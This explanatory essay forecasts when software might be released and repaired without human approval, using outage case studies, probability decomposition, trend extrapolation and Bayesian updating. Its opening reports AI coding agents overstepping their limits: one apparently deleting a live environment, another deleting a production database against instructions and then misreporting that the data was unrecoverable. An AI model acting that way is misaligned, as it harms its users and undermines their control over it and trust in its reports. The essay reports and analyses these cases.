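In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after engineers let its coding agent Kiro make changes. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent chose to delete and recreate an environment. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error, not AI error". It said that an engineer had broader permissions than intended, that Kiro normally prompts for approval before acting, and that any tool or manual command could have caused the same problem. The company also said that the interruption affected only one service in part of China, and that it had since added safeguards such as mandatory peer review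 for access to production.

Both accounts can be true. The wrong permissions made the damage possible, and the agent apparently chose a drastic way to use them. A person with the same access might have done the same, but people who have experienced outages tend to be wary of deleting a live environment. The 13 hours of downtime equal nearly 15 years of what a 99.99% availability target allows. A single event like this outweighs thousands of successful repairs, so average success rates are a poor guide to whether an agent should run unsupervised.

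Replit's agent disobeyed instructions more plainly. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the agent and had told it to make no more changes. It still deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he couldn't get the data back, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from production ones.

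That agent ran on models that are now very old, and newer ones probably ignore instructions less often. But Replit's remedy was to keep the agent from accessing the production database, which prevents deletion even if the agent ignores instructions. AWS follows the same principle in banning deletions by its Ops Agent. Staged release would not have helped Lemkin, because deleting a database affects all its customers at once.

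Conventional automation can fail on a much larger scale. On the night of 19 October 2025, thousands of companies lost service when part of AWS in Virginia broke down. According to Amazon, two copies of a program that maintains internet addresses for a database service interfered with each other. One applied an old set of addresses, and the other then deleted that set as out of date, leaving the database with no address. The program couldn't recover, so engineers had to fix the problem by hand. The database was unreachable for nearly three hours.

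The problem then spread to the system that manages AWS's rented computers. So much work was waiting that tasks timed out before they finished, and retrying them added to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines until the system caught up. Later that morning they switched off another automatic safeguard because it was removing healthy capacity. Full recovery took more than 14 hours.

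This outage is good evidence for the slow case's claim that people are the last resort. The second stage was a metastable failure, the kind for which SREGym's agents never found both causes, and it was also new to the engineers. But the first stage gives some support to the other side. A simple program couldn't detect that deleting the last working address was a mistake, and a language model reviewing the deletion might have. The engineers weren't quick either, and an agent that found the missing address in 10 minutes would have spared customers most of the first three hours.

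These cases are a poor sample for estimating risk. Newspapers report an agent that deletes a database but not one that restarts a service without trouble, and Google chooses what to publish about AI Operator. Comparing agents with people would require the number of changes each made to similar systems and the downtime each caused, which no cloud provider has published.

### When there is no time to ask

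Human approval is slow even when the person does everything right. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *STRATUS* that human approval can hardly keep up with cloud systems where hardware and software fail constantly. If an agent finds the repair in three minutes and an engineer takes five to respond and five more to read the proposal, most of the outage is spent waiting for approval.

Security emergencies strengthen the argument because attackers also move quickly. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released urgent fixes for two critical flaws, The Next Web reported. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI models. News of the flaws had leaked early, and TechTarget's postmortem describes widespread fear that attackers using AI would outpace the repairs. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily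 limited access to their sites.

An agent could have tested and installed the fix on a company's servers within minutes of its release. A company that needed two approvals and a weekly change meeting could have been exposed for days. But SC Media UK reported on 26 October that attacks had succeeded only against a researcher's decoy servers. The emergency shows why companies might want faster repairs, but it isn't evidence that slow approval caused much harm this time.

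Releasing updates quickly also carries risks. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers without releasing it in stages. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and people had to repair many of them by hand. A rushed PHP fix with a similar defect could have taken down more websites than the attackers did.

A company's engineers can decide in advance which emergency actions an agent may take without asking for approval at the time. They might let it install official security fixes for critical flaws immediately, starting with a few servers, and close the site to outside visitors for up to an hour if it detects an attack. Both actions are easy to reverse, and neither requires the agent to find a cause. Because nobody would approve each change, the company would reach the fourth milestone for emergency fixes,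 probably years before it let agents release ordinary features that way. Someone would still be on call in case the site didn't come back.

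## How to combine the evidence into a probability

Benchmark trends are evidence about whether AI will be able to run software, while audit rules and vendors' default settings are evidence about whether companies will let it. Neither gives a probability for the whole claim. A reader can get one by splitting the claim into steps, estimating the probability of each step from the evidence that fits it, and multiplying those probabilities. A few common mistakes can make the answer wrong by a factor of two or more. The probabilities in the worked examples are illustrative.

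### Fixing the claim

The wording of a question can change a forecast more than evidence does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about two outcomes that sound nearly the same. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

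The forecaster first needs to choose a milestone, a place and a date. A claim combining the fourth and fifth milestones might be that in the last three months of 2028, at least 90% of changes to an organisation's customer-facing software go live without a person approving them, and nobody is on call for that software. The claim could be about one named AI company or about most large firms. Either version is precise enough to calculate a Brier score for the forecast later.

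A precise claim also makes it harder to confuse plausible with probable. Frattini and colleagues interviewed four practitioners about their scenario of self-building software, and three rated its plausibility five out of five. The researchers note that these ratings show only that the practitioners didn't dismiss the scenario.

### Three steps

The claim comes true if three things happen:

1. AI exists that can write, check, release and repair the organisation's software, at a price it can pay.
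2. That AI is reliable enough in production, for instance because it keeps services within their error budgets.
3. The organisation removes the human step.

The probability of all three is

P(claim) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2)

Sarma and colleagues make a similar division into capability, deployment and effects on society. Splitting deployment into reliability and permission helps because each requires different evidence. Tests on broken systems give evidence about reliability, while contracts, liability and habit affect permission.

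| Step | One named AI company | Most large firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2. Reliable, given 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3. Human step removed, given 1 and 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| All three | 14% | 1% |

The first step is less likely for large firms because the AI would have to handle old systems with few tests, and because the firms can't spend as much on it as an AI company can.

Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the result, so the step with the most room to rise matters most. If capability were certain, the AI company's figure would rise from 14% to 18%. Certain reliability would raise it to 24%, and a certain decision to remove people would raise it to 48%. For large firms, the same three changes give 3%, 4% and 12%. Working out exactly when AI will be capable enough can add at most four percentage points to the AI company's figure, so finding out how such companies decide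 who approves a release would be a better use of time.

### Steps that depend on each other

In Schwartz and Sober's *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, a plaintiff has to prove three things, and proves each to a probability of 0.6. Multiplying these gives the probability of all three, 0.216, only if they are independent. If they always occur together, the probability is 0.6, and if they tend to exclude one another, it could be as low as zero.

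The steps towards unattended software probably tend to occur together, because fast progress in AI makes all of them more likely. Suppose there is an even chance of fast or slow progress:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 36% |
| Slow progress | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6% |
| Average of the two | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 18% |

Averaging each step first and then multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 9%, half the correct answer. To avoid this, the forecaster has to estimate the third step assuming that AI has already been running live systems reliably. In that case, some competitors have probably dropped review, and insurers and auditors have seen the results, so 0.3 may be too low even if it seems high today.

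The second step's probability depends on when the first step happens as well as whether it does. A company may need 15 months to see an agent succeed 300 times in a row. The company can finish that test by the end of 2028 if a capable agent arrives in mid-2027, but not if the agent arrives in October 2028.

### Too many steps, or too many routes

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. After Trump passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave 74%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. He thinks people forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages having been passed, overlook other routes to the outcome, and avoid probabilities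 close to 0% or 100%. Because of the last habit, a long enough list makes anything look unlikely. Ten stages at 90% each give 35%, and ten at 80% give 11%.

A sceptic could easily make the accelerated case look too unlikely by listing specification, coding, tests, review, security, release, monitoring, repair, audit and insurance as separate hurdles. The same improvement in models would overcome many of them.

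Yudkowsky also used Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances of cryonics working as an example. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. That's fair, since one surprising election doesn't show that splitting a claim into steps usually gives answers that are too low. Three steps seem a reasonable compromise, because each has its own evidence and is uncertain enough to affect the result.

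Other routes matter more for the AI company than the three steps suggest. A new company could start with no human steps to remove. Engineers might also keep approving changes they don't read, but that would count only under a loose wording of the claim.

Listing routes can mislead as well, by making an outcome look too likely, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains. If five AI companies each had a 14% chance and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be

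1 − 0.86⁵ = 53%

But the five companies use similar methods, hire from the same pool of people and follow many of the same laws. If they all succeeded or failed together, the probability would still be 14%. The correct figure is somewhere in between, so a forecast for "an AI company" can be much higher than a forecast for a named one.

### When to follow a trend

A trend is most useful when people have measured the same quantity in the same way for a long time and whatever drives it is likely to continue. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on 53 technologies by pretending to stand at past dates, extrapolating the trend and checking the result. They derived a formula for how the errors grow. In a simplified version, the quantity grows at a steady rate plus a random shock each year, typically of size K. With m years of data, the typical error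 t years ahead is

K × √(t + t² ÷ m)

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from not knowing the true growth rate. With three years of data, the typical error is 1.2K after one year, 1.8K after two and 2.4K after three.

METR's time horizons doubled about 1.7 times a year on the long trend and 3.4 times a year in 2025, so one doubling is a reasonable guess for K. The typical error after two years is then 1.8 doublings, a factor of about 3.5. A forecast of 4,000 hours for the end of 2028 would mean roughly 1,100 to 14,000 hours. Farmer and Lafond's full model lets one year's shock carry over into the next, which makes the errors larger.

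Recent forecasts of AI give a rough check on forecasting accuracy over one and three years. Epoch AI's review of the 2025 survey covered 421 forecasters looking about a year ahead. Their median forecast was 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, they expected 62% and the result was 82%. They were further off on public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

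For forecasts made roughly three years ahead, the best record comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024, with median forecasts 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

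Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing changes and the other that the current trend continues. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individuals, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule either. The questions somewhat favored these rules, because many were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Still, a forecast that departs from a well-measured trend over one to three years should have a specific reason for doing so.

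### When to use a base rate

Nobody has a data series for the share of companies that release software without human approval, so the third step needs a base rate, meaning how often or how quickly similar changes happened before. The usual comparison is electricity, which Sarma and colleagues say took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. At that pace, the chance that most large firms stop requiring human approval by 2028 is practically zero.

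They also give reasons why the comparison may be too pessimistic. Companies can get software through the cloud almost instantly, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and a capable AI could help firms adopt it. Suppose the delay between reliable AI and a change in most large firms is equally likely to be any length from one year to ten. If reliable AI arrived in mid-2027, firms would have 18 months until the end of 2028, and the probability would be 0.5 ÷ 9, or about 6%. Someone who thinks coding agents have spread unusually quickly might say 15%. The average of the two is roughly the 0.1 in the table for large firms.

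Averaging works less well for quantities that grow exponentially. Two of METR's trends lead to 430 and 4,000 hours at the end of 2028. Their ordinary average is about 2,200 hours and depends mostly on the larger number. Averaging the number of doublings instead gives about 1,300 hours. If the milestone requires 2,000 hours, the first average implies that AI will reach it and the second implies that it won't. But only one of the trends exceeds 2,000 hours, so someone who thinks the two equally likely should say 50%. It's usually better to calculate the probability under each trend and then average the probabilities.

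### Several forecasts from one data series

If forecasts have independent errors, averaging them cancels much of the error. If they rely on the same data, it doesn't. When n forecasts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation r, the average is as good as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts. Six forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2. Even an unlimited number of them would be worth only 1.25, so one forecast from a separate source with little correlation adds more than a dozen new ones of the same kind.

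Forecast errors are normally highly correlated even when the methods look different. Moore's law, in its general form, predicts a technology's cost from the passage of time, whereas Wright's law predicts it from the total number of units produced. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes an earlier comparison in which Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the two usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount, so agreement between them is little evidence that either is right.

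Sarma and colleagues think forecasts of general AI are more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, which they call independent methods, have all moved to earlier dates. But they also report that markets often move quickly after the release of a major new AI model, and the researchers who answer surveys have presumably seen the same model. Much of the shared movement could therefore be a response to the same news. The agreement between the AI Futures Project's methods has the same weakness.

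For the three steps, this means looking for evidence with different sources of error. METR's time horizons, OpenAI's records of its own agents, and Google's rules for AI Operator could all be misleading, but probably for different reasons.

### Updating on one surprising result

Bayes' rule tells a forecaster how far to move after a new result. In its simplest form,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

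The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

For example, Mythos Preview roughly doubled the record time horizon at 80% success this spring, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was still answering its survey. Suppose a forecaster previously thought horizons were equally likely to be doubling every four months or every seven. The forecaster also thinks a jump this large between two records has a 30% chance on the faster trend and 10% on the slower one. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, and the probability of the faster trend rises from 50% to 75%.

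If AI has a 95% chance of being capable by the end of 2028 on the faster trend and 65% on the slower one, the probability of the first step rises from 0.8 to 0.875. With the other steps unchanged, the overall probability for the AI company rises from 14% to 16%. If news with the same likelihood ratio were instead about the third step, such as an AI company ending approvals for a major product, it would raise that step's probability from 0.3 to 0.56 and the overall probability from 14% to 27%.

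A surprising result is weaker evidence if measurement error could have produced it. Suppose an unlucky choice of tasks could add 10 percentage points to the chance of such a jump on either trend, raising it from 30% to 40% on the faster trend and from 10% to 20% on the slower one. The likelihood ratio is then 40 ÷ 20 = 2, and the faster trend's probability rises only to 67%. The forecaster should also count the result only once, so if experts move their dates earlier because of Mythos Preview, their new dates aren't separate evidence.

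Choosing the likelihoods before the result arrives helps, because almost any result can seem expected afterwards. Sarma and colleagues recommend writing down what would trigger a rethink, and one of their triggers is AI that completes multiweek software projects alone. By November, the best models could complete tasks about one working week long with 50% success, so a forecaster should decide now how the next few doublings in task length would change the forecast.

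### Deliberate delay

Most of the evidence comes from a period when AI development faced little restraint, which may be changing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a general pause but proposes laws that would limit how fast AI can improve itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which may increase.

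A wait costs less time than its length suggests, because researchers can go on using the previous model. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one, a wait of w days delays progress by w × (1 − 1/s) days. With six new models by the end of 2028, the total delay would be:

| Wait per model | If each model makes research 1.3x as fast | If each makes it 1.8x as fast |
|---|---|---|
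| 14 days | 19 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 83 days | 160 days |
| 90 days | 125 days | 240 days |

METR measured the 1.8x between two models on one research task that suited AI, so it is probably too high for research as a whole. Even so, the longest wait delays capability by about eight months, and Anthropic's current wait delays it by just over one month.

Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay matters much less for a 25-month forecast than for a race between companies.

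Such delays mainly lower the probability of the first step, and they might raise the probability of the second. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic used the extra time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Companies that spend a delay making agents safer could trust them sooner.

A binding rule that a person must approve each release would lower the probability of the third step much more. If the rule covered the company, the claim would be false for as long as the company obeyed it. With a 20% chance of such a rule by the end of 2028, the AI company's 14.4% would fall to 0.8 × 14.4 = 11.5%. This adjustment is correct only if the 0.3 for the third step assumed no such rule. Otherwise it counts the risk twice. Amodei's five principles cover risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators, limits on self-improvement and the pace of development.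 None of them would by itself require a person to approve ordinary software releases.

To restate a forecast that assumes no slowdown, the forecaster needs probabilities for more than one date. Suppose a forecast gives 45% by the end of April 2028 and 60% by the end of December. If a slowdown would cost eight months, AI would be only as far along in December as the forecast had expected in April, so the probability with a slowdown is 45%. With a 30% chance of that slowdown, the restated forecast is

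0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 45% = 55.5%

A slowdown wouldn't always require adjusting a forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that progress "will still seem fast". A signatory of this summer's open letter on pacing AI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. With that kind of slowdown, a forecast that extends today's rate to 2028 would not be too early, but one that relies on AI speeding up its own development, as the AI Futures Project's does, could be.
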